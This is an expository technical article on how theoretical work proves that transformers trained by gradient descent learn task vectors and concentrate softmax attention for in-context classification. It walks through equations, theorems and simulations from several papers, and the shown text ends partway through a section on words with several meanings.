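# Proofs that transformers learn task vectors: softmax attention, in-context classification and factual recall

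## Task vectors and what a proof about training can show

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, illustrate it with the prompt "Japan Tokyo France Paris China", which a model should continue with "Beijing". The word "capital" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model has to infer the task from the pairs. Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris are the *demonstrations*, and China is the *query*, the last input, which the model must answer.

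Since 2023, experiments have shown that language models often represent the task demonstrated in a prompt by a single internal vector, called a *task vector*. Copying this vector into a prompt without demonstrations can make the model perform the task there too. These experiments don't explain why training produces task vectors. A smaller body of mathematical work tries to prove, for transformers simple enough to analyse, that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, leads to a task vector or to the attention pattern behind one.

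"Task vector" can also mean a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in this sense and proves results about combining and removing skills. The task vector of in-context learning is instead an activation that the model computes afresh from each prompt.

### The parts of a transformer

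A transformer first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called its *embedding*. Each embedding is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and related words may share a direction. The network then updates these vectors layer by layer.

Attention is the part that moves information from one position in the prompt to another. Write $p_1, \dots, p_l$ for the vectors of the demonstrations and $p_q$ for the vector of the query. In the form that Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?*, analyse, softmax attention computes

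$$
\sum_{i=1}^{l} \alpha_i\, W_V\, p_i, \qquad
\alpha_i = \frac{\exp\!\big((W_K p_i)^\top W_Q p_q\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{l} \exp\!\big((W_K p_j)^\top W_Q p_q\big)} .
$$

The query matrix $W_Q$ transforms the vector at the current position, and the key matrix $W_K$ transforms the vectors it can attend to. The inner product of the two results is a score, which is high when they point the same way. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, so the weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and add up to 1. The value matrix $W_V$ transforms each attended vector, and the layer adds up the results, each weighted by its $\alpha_i$.

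The exponential in softmax matters a great deal for the theorems because it lets training push nearly all the attention onto a few demonstrations just by widening the gaps between scores. A demonstration that scores 3 points higher than another receives about 20 times the weight, and one that scores 7 points higher receives about 1,100 times the weight. Many earlier proofs used linear attention, which drops the softmax and weights each vector by its raw score. This makes the algebra far easier because each weight depends on only one score, but it also means that raising one demonstration's score no longer lowers the weights of the others.

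A layer of a full-size model has many such attention units, called heads, followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. In its simplest form the MLP multiplies a vector by a matrix, sets the negative entries of the result to zero (an operation called ReLU) and multiplies by a second matrix. Each layer adds its results to what was there before. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at the last position after layer $\ell$, then

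$$
h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j},
$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP and $a_{\ell j}$ the output of head $j$. This running sum is the *residual stream*. It carries the query's own embedding forward, which means that attention need not reproduce the word "China" and can supply just the missing information that the task is about capitals. For some factual tasks, Merullo and colleagues found in 2024, the model's answer does come from an addition of this kind.

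Layer normalisation rescales vectors to keep their size under control. The simplified version in Bu and colleagues' model divides a vector by its length, leaving only its direction. At the end, the network compares the final vector with the vector of each word in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

Training aims to reduce a *loss*, a number that is large when the predictions are bad. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. It never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model to become more confident. Hinge loss suits tasks with two labels, $z = +1$ and $z = -1$. For a model output $F$ it equals $\max\{0,\, 1 - zF\}$, which is exactly zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight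 and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. The step size is the learning rate, $\eta$. Stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch of training examples to compute each step.

### How researchers found task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model first condenses the demonstrations into a rule and then applies the rule to the query. The two stages are hard to separate because attention gives every layer access to both the demonstrations and the query. To separate them, they ran the model on a prompt with a dummy query, such as "Plum" in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", and recorded the vector at the last arrow in some middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" without demonstrations and replaced the vector at the arrow in that layer with the recorded one. In this second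 run, information about the task could come only from the recorded vector, which could not depend on corn.

Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without the transplanted vector, accuracy was 10–20%. The researchers also tested vectors that conflicted with the demonstrations. When they gave the model examples of turning present-tense verbs into the past tense but inserted the vector for turning them into gerunds, it produced gerunds 95% of the time. For two other pairs of conflicting tasks, the model followed the vector 77–78% of the time.

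Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the same phenomenon to particular attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. Next they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which show no consistent task, and swapped in one head's average output at a time to see how much it raised the probability of the right answer. A few heads stood out. In GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, the researchers picked the top ten, and these mostly attended to the answers in the demonstrations. The sum of their average outputs is what Todd and colleagues call a *function vector*. Adding it to the residual stream of GPT-J raised accuracy on bare queries from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, accuracy went from 8.2% to 83.8%. (These tests used only queries that the model could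 answer when it had ten demonstrations, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.)

Hendel and colleagues overwrite an activation with their vector, while Todd and colleagues add theirs to it, but theoretical papers often treat the two vectors as one idea. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines a task vector as successfully formed only if inserting it gives results close to those of in-context learning and better than those of the query alone.

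More recently, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the vector arises from the demonstrations. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, they masked the attention of a small Gemma model so that the last position could see only one demonstration besides the query, and extracted a function vector for each demonstration. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. When some demonstrations fitted several possible tasks, the relevant heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. These results are encouraging for the theorists because their one-layer models compute a softmax-weighted sum.

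Less encouragingly, a single vector often fails on harder tasks. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared several extraction methods on newer models. On Qwen3 8B, the method of Hendel and colleagues scored 94.5% at converting text to uppercase, where in-context learning scored 100%. It scored only 9.4% at both reversing a sequence and removing duplicates, where in-context learning scored 67.2% and 76.6%. Function vectors did better on these two tasks (21.1% and 57.0%) but still fell short of in-context learning.

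The formula for attention suggests one reason. Let $w$ be the share of a head's attention that falls outside the demonstrations, and $u'$ the output it would give if the demonstrations were masked. Splitting the sum into two parts shows that the head's actual output is exactly

$$
u = w\,u' + b,
$$

where $b$ is the contribution of the demonstrations. So the demonstrations do two things: they add a vector, and they shrink what the head would otherwise have produced. A fixed vector added to the residual stream reproduces at most the addition. When Xiong and colleagues replayed both effects at every position, accuracy on Qwen3 8B rose to 60.2% for reversal and 65.6% for removing duplicates. The theorems about task vectors mostly concern tasks like naming capitals, where a single vector works comparatively well.

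### Constructions, loss landscapes and training dynamics

Hendel and colleagues acknowledged that they could not explain how the vector forms or how the model uses it. Theorists have offered three kinds of result about how transformers learn in context, some of which are easy to overinterpret.

A *construction* shows that suitable weights exist. The author writes the weights down and checks that a transformer with those weights performs the task. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, did this for linear regression, where each demonstration is a pair $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = Wx_i$ for some unknown matrix $W$. Suppose we start from the guess $W = 0$ and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error over $N$ demonstrations. The new guess is $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, and its prediction for a query $x$ is

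$$
\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x).
$$

A linear attention layer can compute exactly this, with $x_i$ as the key, $y_i$ as the value and $x_i^\top x$ as the score, so one layer can reproduce one step of learning. This does not show that training a transformer would produce those weights. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers and found that the weights did match their construction, but they showed this by experiment rather than by proof.

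A *loss-landscape* result relates the weights to the training objective by treating the loss as the height of a surface over all possible settings of the weights. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved that for a single linear attention layer, the lowest point of this surface implements one step of gradient descent, with the gradient first multiplied by a matrix adapted to the data. For deeper networks, they proved that certain *critical points*, where the slope is zero, implement several such steps. This result is weaker because a critical point may be a saddle, from which the surface still falls in some direction, rather than a minimum.

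In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied linear transformers on prompts with an arrow token between each input and its answer. They proved that the gradient can be made arbitrarily small within a family of structured weights under which the arrow positions collect weighted sums of all the demonstrations. They present this as evidence that task vectors emerge from optimisation. However, the theorem does not follow training from any starting point, so it does not rule out gradient descent ending up somewhere else.

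Their analysis predicts where task vectors should fail. If an inserted vector acts like a single demonstration $(x_1, y_1)$, the formula above gives a prediction proportional to $y_1 (x_1^\top x)$, so every query gets a multiple of the same answer, $y_1$. This is a rank-one map, and many tasks need a map of higher rank. Dong and colleagues designed tasks that no rank-one map can solve and found that task vectors failed on them in practical language models.

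A *training-dynamics* theorem shows that training reaches good weights by tracking the weights from a stated initialisation to where they end up. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that for one layer of linear attention on regression tasks, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reaches a global minimum from a suitable random start. The loss is not convex, so descent could have got stuck in a flat spot or a local dip. Knowing the end point exactly also let them show that the trained layer copes with several kinds of new data but fails when the distribution of the inputs $x_i$ changes.

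Linear attention, though, omits the softmax, which a model uses to pick out the relevant demonstrations. *In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (2023) is an early analysis of training dynamics with softmax attention, again for regression. Li and colleagues then combined softmax attention with a ReLU MLP and studied classification, which is closer to the tasks in which researchers had found task vectors. Each of these theorems holds for one architecture, one model of the data and one way of initializing the weights, and may be little help in predicting what happens in other settings.

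### How to read the theorems

Most of the theorems hold "with high probability", or with probability at least $1-\delta$. The randomness comes from the initial weights and the training sample, and an unlucky draw of either could make a theorem's conclusion fail. $\delta$ can be as small as the reader likes, but a smaller $\delta$ requires stricter conditions. For instance, one condition in Bu and colleagues' paper requires the number of training examples to grow with $K\log(1/\delta)$, where $K$ is the number of tasks. Cutting the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% only doubles $K\log(1/\delta)$.

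The theorems also use shorthand for how quantities grow. A quantity is $O(n)$ if, once $n is large enough, it is at most some constant times $n$. It is $\Omega(n)$ if it is at least some positive constant times $n$, and $\Theta(n)$ if both hold. As $n$ grows, an error of $\Theta(1)$ therefore stays above some fixed positive level, while an error of $o(1)$ shrinks towards zero.

This notation omits the constants, which can matter in these papers. Bu and colleagues assume that the embedding dimension, the number of examples and several other quantities exceed certain expressions times a "sufficiently large" constant, whose value they do not give. Such a theorem can show that more tasks call for more data, and roughly at what rate, but not whether a particular model with 4,096 dimensions meets the conditions.

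## Attention concentrates on the relevant demonstrations

*Attention concentration* means that nearly all the softmax weight falls on the demonstrations relevant to the query. In the theorems below, a demonstration is relevant if its input shares a certain feature with the query. Proving concentration means proving that training drives $\gamma$, the total weight on the other demonstrations, towards zero.

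### The simplest case: regression with separate features

Huang, Cheng and Liang proved this for regression in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*. Every input in their prompts is one of $K$ features $v_1, \dots, v_K$, which are orthogonal unit vectors. The answer to an input $x$ is $w^\top x$, where the random vector $w$ changes from prompt to prompt. Two demonstrations with the same feature therefore have the same answer, while the answers for different features are uncorrelated. If the query is $v_k$, the model only has to find a demonstration with $v_k$ and copy its answer.

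The model is a single softmax layer in a simplified form. Demonstration $x_i$ gets the score $x_i^\top Q\, x_q$, where $x_q$ is the query and $Q$ is a trainable matrix that starts at zero. The output is the average of the demonstrations' answers, weighted by attention. Write $s_m$ for the share of attention on demonstrations with feature $v_m$. Averaged over $w$, the squared error for the query $v_k$ is

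$$
(1-s_k)^2 + \sum_{m\neq k} s_m^2 ,
$$

which is zero only if $s_k = 1$. On this task, then, concentrating attention is the only way to get rid of the error.

Let $A_k = v_k^\top Q v_k$ be the score of a matching demonstration when the query is $v_k$, and $B_{k,n} = v_n^\top Q v_k$ the score of a demonstration with some other feature $v_n$. Differentiating half the squared error through the softmax gives the effect of one step of gradient descent on $A_k$:

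$$
A_k \;\leftarrow\; A_k + \eta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{x_q = v_k\}\; s_k \Big((1-s_k)^2 + \sum_{m\neq k} s_m^2\Big)\Big].
$$

The added term is never negative, so the matching score never decreases. For each prompt whose query is $v_k$, the term is the attention already on the matching demonstrations times the remaining error. The score therefore grows slowly at first, when the matching demonstrations get little attention, and again at the end, when little error is left.

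Suppose all the features are about equally common. At the start, every feature gets about $1/K$ of the attention, and about $1/K$ of the prompts have $v_k$ as their query, so $A_k$ grows by about $\eta/K^2$ per step. The other scores change by only about $\eta/K^3$. After $O(K^2 \log K/\eta)$ steps, $A_k$ reaches about $\log K$. A matching demonstration then has about $K$ times the weight of any other, which offsets the others being about $K$ times as numerous. A second phase of $O\big(K\log(K/\sqrt{\epsilon})/(\epsilon\eta)\big)$ steps brings the loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum. At that point $(1-s_k)^2 \le O(\epsilon)$ with high probability, provided the prompts are long enough for every feature to appear many times.

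Training proceeds differently if one feature, $v_1$, makes up a constant fraction of all inputs and each of the others only about $1/K$. For the query $v_1$, matching demonstrations already have a sizeable share of the attention, and training goes straight to the final phase. For a rare query $v_k$, the common feature interferes and training passes through four phases.

| Phase | Main change for a rare query $v_k$ | Steps, up to a constant |
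|---|---|---|
| 1 | The score of the common feature falls to about $-\tfrac12\log K$ | $K^{1.98}\log K/\eta$ |
| 2 | The matching score rises to about $\tfrac12\log K$ | $K^{2}\log K/\eta$ |
| 3 | The matching score reaches $\log K$, and matching demonstrations get a constant share of attention | $K^{1.5}\log K/\eta$ |
| 4 | The matching share approaches 1 | $K\log(K/\sqrt{\epsilon})/(\epsilon\eta)$ |

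The switch happens at $-\tfrac12 \log K$ because two rates become equal there. Once $s_1$ is small, the common feature's score falls at a rate of about $s_1^2/K$, while the matching score rises at about $1/K^2$. These rates are equal when $s_1$ is about $1/\sqrt{K}$, and attention falls to that level when the common feature's score is about $-\tfrac12\log K$. The model eventually answers rare queries as accurately as common ones, but only after far more training.

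### Inputs that match only in part

In that setting a relevant demonstration has exactly the same input as the query. Li and colleagues allow inputs that match in one respect and differ in another. Each of their inputs has the form

$$
x = \mu_j + \kappa\, \nu_k ,
$$

where $\mu_j$ is one of $M_1$ *relevant patterns*, $\nu_k$ is one of $M_2$ *irrelevant patterns*, and $\kappa$ is a random number between at most $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. All the patterns are at right angles to each other and have the same length $\beta \ge 1$. As an illustration, the inputs could be news reports, with $\mu_j$ for the topic and $\nu_k$ for the house style of the newspaper.

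Each task has two *decisive* patterns, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, chosen from the relevant patterns. Inputs with $\mu_+$ get the label $+1$ and inputs with $\mu_-$ get $-1$, whatever their irrelevant part. All other inputs get a random label. There are $M_1(M_1-1)$ such tasks. One might label sport $+1$ and politics $-1$, while another labels politics $+1$ and weather $-1$. Because a pattern's label depends on the task, the model can't memorise a fixed label for each pattern.

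The prompt is a matrix with one column per demonstration. Each column stacks the input on top of its label, and the query's column has zeros where the label would go:

$$
P = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_l & x_q \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_l & 0 \end{pmatrix},
\qquad y_i \in \{q, -q\}.
$$

The fixed vector $q$ stands for the label $+1$, and $-q$ stands for $-1$. In a training prompt, each demonstration carries $\mu_+$ with probability $\alpha/2$, $\mu_-$ with probability $\alpha/2$, and one of the other relevant patterns otherwise. So $\alpha$ (without a subscript) is the expected fraction of demonstrations that carry a decisive pattern.

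The model has one softmax head followed by an MLP with $m$ ReLU neurons. Its output $F$ is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. On average, half of the weights are $+1/m$ and the rest are $-1/m$. The sign of $F$ is the predicted label. Training uses the hinge loss and stochastic gradient descent.

An untrained layer that attended equally to everything would be useless here, because about as many demonstrations carry $q$ as $-q$. The labels would nearly cancel, and the remainder would be unrelated to the query.

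### What the theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 requires that the training tasks be balanced, in the sense that they map every relevant pattern to $+1$ and to $-1$ equally often. It also assumes that the two labels are about equally common among the training prompts. For a target error $\epsilon$, it then sets four conditions:

- The number of neurons satisfies $m \ge \Omega(M_1^2 \log M_1)$.
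- The batch size satisfies $B \ge \Omega\big(\max\{\epsilon^{-2}, M_1\}\log M_1\big)$.
- Training prompts have at least $\max\{\Omega(\log M_1/\alpha),\, \Omega(1/(\beta^2\alpha))\}$ demonstrations. Test prompts have at least $1/\alpha'$, where $\alpha'/2$ is the minimum fraction of test demonstrations that share the query's pattern.
- The number of steps is $T = \Theta\big(\eta^{-1} M_1\, \alpha^{-2/3} \beta^{-2/3} \sqrt{\log M_1}\big)$, with a learning rate of at most 1.

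With high probability, the trained model then has an expected hinge loss of $O(\epsilon)$, averaged over all $M_1(M_1-1)$ tasks, including those that training left out. (The guarantee can only apply to queries with a decisive pattern, since the labels of all other inputs are random.)

The prompt-length condition makes it unlikely that a training prompt contains too few demonstrations with the query's pattern. The batch-size condition keeps the random error in each gradient small. The number of steps includes a factor of $M_1$ because only about one training query in $M_1$ has any given pattern, so the weights for that pattern grow by an amount of order $\eta/M_1$ per step. It also includes a factor of $\sqrt{\log M_1}$ because the weights have to reach a size of that order.

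Li and colleagues show that the output $F$ contains a term that grows like $\alpha^2(\eta T)^3$. The hinge loss vanishes only once $F$ reaches 1 in size, so the required number of steps $T$ scales as $\alpha^{-2/3}$. Halving the fraction of decisive demonstrations therefore doubles the prompt length the theorem requires but raises the number of steps by only about 59%. In their simulations, the required prompt length did grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$, and the required number of steps in proportion to $\alpha^{-2/3}$.

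### Why the weights concentrate

The ReLU makes the proof harder because a neuron with a negative input passes no gradient back to the attention weights. Li and colleagues address this with "lucky neurons", a constant fraction of the neurons that are active at initialisation on prompts whose correct label matches the sign of the neuron's output weight. They prove that these neurons stay active and grow throughout training, so the gradient does not vanish too early.

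For a query with pattern $\mu_j$, this gradient mainly increases the component of $W_Q p_q$ along $\mu_j$, at a rate proportional to $\gamma$, the attention still on the wrong demonstrations. The growth along any other relevant pattern is smaller by a factor of order $1/M_1$, and along any irrelevant pattern by a factor of order $1/M_2$. The same holds for the keys $W_K p_i$. By the end of training, each projection has a component of order $\sqrt{\log M_1}$ along its own relevant pattern and almost nothing along the others.

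If a key and a query carry the same relevant pattern, two components of order $\sqrt{\log M_1}$ multiply to give a score of order $\log M_1$. If they carry different patterns, the score is smaller by a factor of order $1/M_1$, so it is close to zero. The gap $g$ between the two scores is therefore about $C\log M_1$ for some constant $C$.

The softmax does the rest. If a fraction $r$ of the demonstrations share the query's pattern, the weight on the others is

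$$
\gamma = \frac{1-r}{(1-r) + r\,e^{g}} \;\le\; \frac{1-r}{r}\, e^{-g} .
$$

Substituting $r = \alpha/2$ and $g = C\log M_1$ gives $\gamma \le \frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\, M_1^{-C}$. This is Li and colleagues' Corollary 4.3, by which the total weight on the matching demonstrations is at least $1-\Theta(M_1^{-C})$ for any constant $C > 1$.

Suppose a prompt has 20 demonstrations, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $M_1 = 6$. Of these, 8 share the query's pattern and have the label $+1$, 8 have the other decisive pattern and the label $-1$, and the remaining 4 have random labels. With a score gap of $g$, the matching demonstrations get a total weight of $8e^g/(8e^g+12)$. The last column of the table gives the average label that the attention layer passes on, from the worst to the best case for the four random labels.

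| Score gap | Weight on matching demonstrations | Average label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| $\log 6 \approx 1.8$ | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.73 |
| $2\log 6 \approx 3.6$ | 0.96 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| $3\log 6 \approx 5.4$ | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With no gap, the sign of the average depends entirely on the four random labels. With a gap of $2\log 6$, each matching demonstration has a weight of 0.12 and each of the others about 0.003, so the random labels barely affect the average.

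### How the MLP reads the label

After training, the weighted sum of the columns is close to the matching pattern stacked on top of its label, $(\mu_j;\, zq)$, where $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The MLP has to turn this vector into a number with the same sign as $z$ for every pattern $\mu_j$.

Proposition 4.5 describes the neurons that achieve this, which make up a constant fraction of all neurons. Each neuron responds to its input through one row of $W_O W_V$, where $W_O$ is the first weight matrix of the MLP. The upper part of that row aligns almost exactly with the average of all the relevant patterns, with a cosine of at least $1-\Theta(1/M_2)$. The lower part aligns almost exactly with $q$ if the neuron's output weight is positive and with $-q$ if it is negative, with a cosine of at least $1-\Theta(1/M_1)$.

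Every relevant pattern has the same inner product with the average of them all, so the upper part contributes the same amount, $c$, whichever pattern the query has. The lower part contributes $+hz$ in positive neurons and $-hz$ in negative ones, for some $h > 0$. Up to scale, and treating all these neurons as equally strong, the output is

$$
F \;\propto\; \mathrm{ReLU}(c + hz) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - hz),
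$$

which has the sign of $z$. In the proof, the label term outweighs the pattern term, so the neurons of the wrong sign drop to zero altogether. The pattern decides where attention goes but has no say in the answer, which is why the same neurons can serve every task.

The remaining neurons stay small, and removing them adds at most $O(M_1^{-1/2})$ to the error bound. Removing a fraction $R$ of the large neurons causes an error of at least order $R$. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.6$, about 15% of the neurons stayed small, and removing them did no harm.

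### What the simulations found

Li and colleagues trained this one-layer model with $M_1 = 6$ relevant and $M_2 = 24$ irrelevant patterns in 30 dimensions. Each training prompt had 20 demonstrations with $\alpha = 0.8$, and the prompts covered 6 of the 30 possible tasks.

The weights behaved much as the theorem predicts. The query and key projections grew during training, with nearly all of their length along the relevant pattern, and attention shifted to the demonstrations that shared the query's pattern. These measurements used test inputs with new patterns made by mixing the trained ones, a harder case that a separate theorem covers. The researchers also tracked ten neurons over 400 epochs. Some stayed small, and the rest turned towards the average pattern and towards $q$ or $-q$, depending on their sign.

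They also compared the trained transformer with logistic regression, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers that learned from the same demonstrations. When 80% of the demonstrations carried a decisive pattern, the transformer had little advantage. At 60%, it needed the fewest demonstrations to reach a small error. The transformer had already learned during training which parts of an input to ignore, while the other methods could learn only from the prompt.

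These are small simulations on data that fit the theorem's assumptions exactly. They support the account of how this model works, but they don't show that attention heads in a language model develop the same way.

### Is this a task vector?

The attention layer condenses the demonstrations into one vector, but that vector represents the answer to one query rather than the task. Within the same task, the lower half of the vector is close to $q$ for a query with the pattern $\mu_+$ and close to $-q$ for a query with $\mu_-$.

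The layer's output would fail the transplant test of Hendel and colleagues. Suppose we record this output for a query about sport, which the task labels $+1$, and insert it while the model processes a query about politics. The MLP would then give the wrong label, $+1$. The model has no residual stream to carry the second query past the attention layer, so the inserted vector would produce the same label for every query. A task vector for capitals, by contrast, has to lead to Beijing for China and Paris for France.

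The proof also needs at least one demonstration that shares the query's pattern, because otherwise the layer has no correct label to copy. Li and colleagues sketch an extension in which several patterns belong to the same class, but it too requires a demonstration with the query's own pattern. The prompt "Japan Tokyo France Paris China" contains no demonstration with China, so copying the label of a match can't produce "Beijing". The theorem does show that gradient descent can train a softmax head to pick out the right demonstrations, which is one ingredient of the heads behind function vectors.

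### Softmax classification as gradient descent

The same attention formula can also be read as a learning algorithm. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, consider a classifier that fits the demonstrations by *kernel gradient descent*. A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a measure of the similarity of two inputs. If the classifier starts with no preference between classes and takes one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss over $n$ demonstrations, its class scores for a query become

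$$
\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, k(x_i, x_q),
$$

where $y_i$ now has a 1 in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. (The step also changes all class scores by an equal amount, which has no effect on the probabilities.) Each demonstration thus votes for its own class in proportion to its similarity to the query.

For inputs of norm 1, the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ is proportional to $\exp(x^\top x'/\sigma^2)$, which is the numerator of a softmax weight. Softmax attention also divides by the sum of these terms. This division in effect makes the learning rate depend on the prompt, so that it is lower when many demonstrations lie close to the query and higher when few do.

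On this reading, concentrated attention corresponds to a narrow kernel. If a matching input has an inner product of 1 with the query and a non-matching input has 0, the score gap is $1/\sigma^2$. The gap of $2\log 6$ in the example above corresponds to $\sigma^2 \approx 0.28$. As the gap grows, the kernel narrows until only the closest matches get significant weight.

Dragutinović and colleagues prove only that suitable weights exist, but they also trained softmax layers to see what they would learn. Their task had five classes, each a region of a sphere, so a query usually resembled some demonstrations without exactly matching any. With 100 demonstrations in five dimensions, the trained layer's predictions were almost the same as those of one kernel step with well-chosen settings. With the kernel fixed at a poor width, the adjustable learning rate didn't help much. With a good width but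 a constant learning rate, accuracy was about as high as for full softmax attention, but the loss was worse. So most of the advantage in accuracy came from learning the kernel width, which controls how narrowly the layer focuses on demonstrations similar to the query.

In their experiments, most trained layers attended to similar demonstrations and copied their labels, but others attended to the most distant demonstrations and ruled out their labels. Li and colleagues start from diagonal weights that already give matching demonstrations slightly higher scores, which probably helps steer training away from the second solution.

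Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, come closer to a representation of the task itself. Their labels come from a linear rule, $y_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i^\top\theta^*)$, and the model has to output the direction of $\theta^*$ rather than the label of a query. The prompt contains the vectors $z_i = y_i x_i$ and, in its last column, a current guess $\theta$. Measure the guess by the exponential loss

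$$
L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\theta^\top z_i}.
$$

Taking the gradient and dividing it by the loss gives

$$
-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}\, z_i}{\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}} ,
$$

which is a softmax-weighted sum of the $z_i$ with scores $-\theta^\top z_i$. The residual stream adds a multiple of this sum to $\theta$, so one attention layer performs exactly one step of *normalised* gradient descent. Several layers perform several steps.

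The attention pattern is quite different from the one in Li and colleagues' theorem. The highest scores go to the demonstrations that the current guess classifies worst, and every demonstration keeps some weight. Zhang and Cao also train a single layer to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent, starting from zero weights and using Gaussian inputs, and prove that the weights converge to finite values that implement a normalised step instead. Applying the trained layer $L$ times gives an estimate of $\theta^*$ whose error in direction shrinks like $1/L + d/n$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the dimension of the inputs. The proof doesn't cover training all the layers together, but a 20-layer model they trained that way ended up with the same structure.

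The final $\theta$ depends on the demonstrations and the starting guess but not on any query, and the sign of $\theta^\top x$ classifies a new input $x$ even if no demonstration resembles it. In these respects, $\theta$ is more like a task vector than the copied label is. But this model has a dedicated slot for $\theta$ and is trained directly on what to put there, whereas a language model trained to predict answers has no such slot or training.

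A transformer can also use demonstrations to identify a task from a known family. In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) construct a transformer that compares the demonstrations with a set of reference functions and combines the values of the closest functions at the query. In an experiment on quadratic polynomials from a hidden two-dimensional family, a trained transformer reached a mean squared error of 0.078 with four demonstrations. Ridge regression, which had to fit all 21 coefficients from each prompt, needed 20 demonstrations to do at least as well. Their theorems bound the error of the transformer that best fits the training data, but don't show that gradient descent finds it.

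## Separating the task from the label: words with several meanings

In Li and colleagues' model, each input has one relevant pattern, and every task uses the same two label vectors, $q$ and $-q$. But a word can have several features. A Ferrari is both a car and Italian, and the prompt determines which of these matters. Bu, Huang and colleagues modelled such words in *Provably Transformers Harness Multi-Concept Word Semantics for Efficient In-Context Learning* (2024), which came before their paper on vector arithmetic. In their model, each task also has its own labels. They proved that a one-layer transformer learns to classify these words, with an error that falls exponentially during training. Their proof also separates what attention learns about the label from what it learns about the task.

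### The word model

The model has $K_1$ *concepts*, each of which defines a task. Concept $k$ has two opposed word features, $\mu_k^+$ and $\mu_k^-$, and two matching label features, $q_k^+$ and $q_k^-$. If the concept is country of origin, for instance, $\mu_k^+$ might mean Italian and $\mu_k^-$ German. There are also $K_2$ irrelevant features that no task asks about. A word $x$ and its label $y$ are sums of features plus a little Gaussian noise:

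$$
x = Mz + \xi_x, \qquad y = Qz + \xi_y .
$$

The columns of $M$ are the $K = 2K_1 + K_2$ word features, and the columns of $Q$ are the corresponding label features (zero for the irrelevant ones). Each entry of $z$ is 0 or 1 and switches one feature off or on. Because the word and its label share $z$, the label contains a feature for every concept that the word has.

All word features have the same length, $u$, and all label features have the same length, $v$. Features of different concepts are at right angles. The two features of one concept have opposite meanings, but their inner product is positive, which represents what they have in common. For example, "Italian" and "German" are both nationalities.

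A prompt has $L$ demonstrations and a query that all share one concept. Each demonstration has $\mu_k^+$ or $\mu_k^-$ with equal probability. Every feature outside the concept is present with probability $1/K$, so a word has about one extra feature on average. The transformer must decide whether the query has $\mu_k^+$ or $\mu_k^-$.

### Splitting a feature into two directions

For each concept, define

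$$
a_k = \frac{\mu_k^+ + \mu_k^-}{2}, \qquad b_k = \frac{\mu_k^+ - \mu_k^-}{2},
$$

so that $\mu_k^+ = a_k + b_k$ and $\mu_k^- = a_k - b_k$. The vector $a_k$ is the same for both features and is therefore the *task direction*. The vector $b_k$ is the *within-task direction*, whose sign gives the label. Bu and colleagues call them the high-level concept feature and the low-level semantic label feature.

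The two directions are orthogonal because $\mu_k^+$ and $\mu_k^-$ are equally long:

$$
\langle a_k, b_k\rangle = \tfrac14\big(\|\mu_k^+\|^2 - \|\mu_k^-\|^2\big) = 0 .
$$

Their lengths depend on how much the two features overlap:

$$
\|a_k\|^2 = \tfrac12\big(u^2 + \langle\mu_k^+,\mu_k^-\rangle\big), \qquad
\|b_k\|^2 = \tfrac12\big(u^2 - \langle\mu_k^+,\mu_k^-\rangle\big).
$$

Since the inner product is positive, $a_k$ is always longer than $b_k$.

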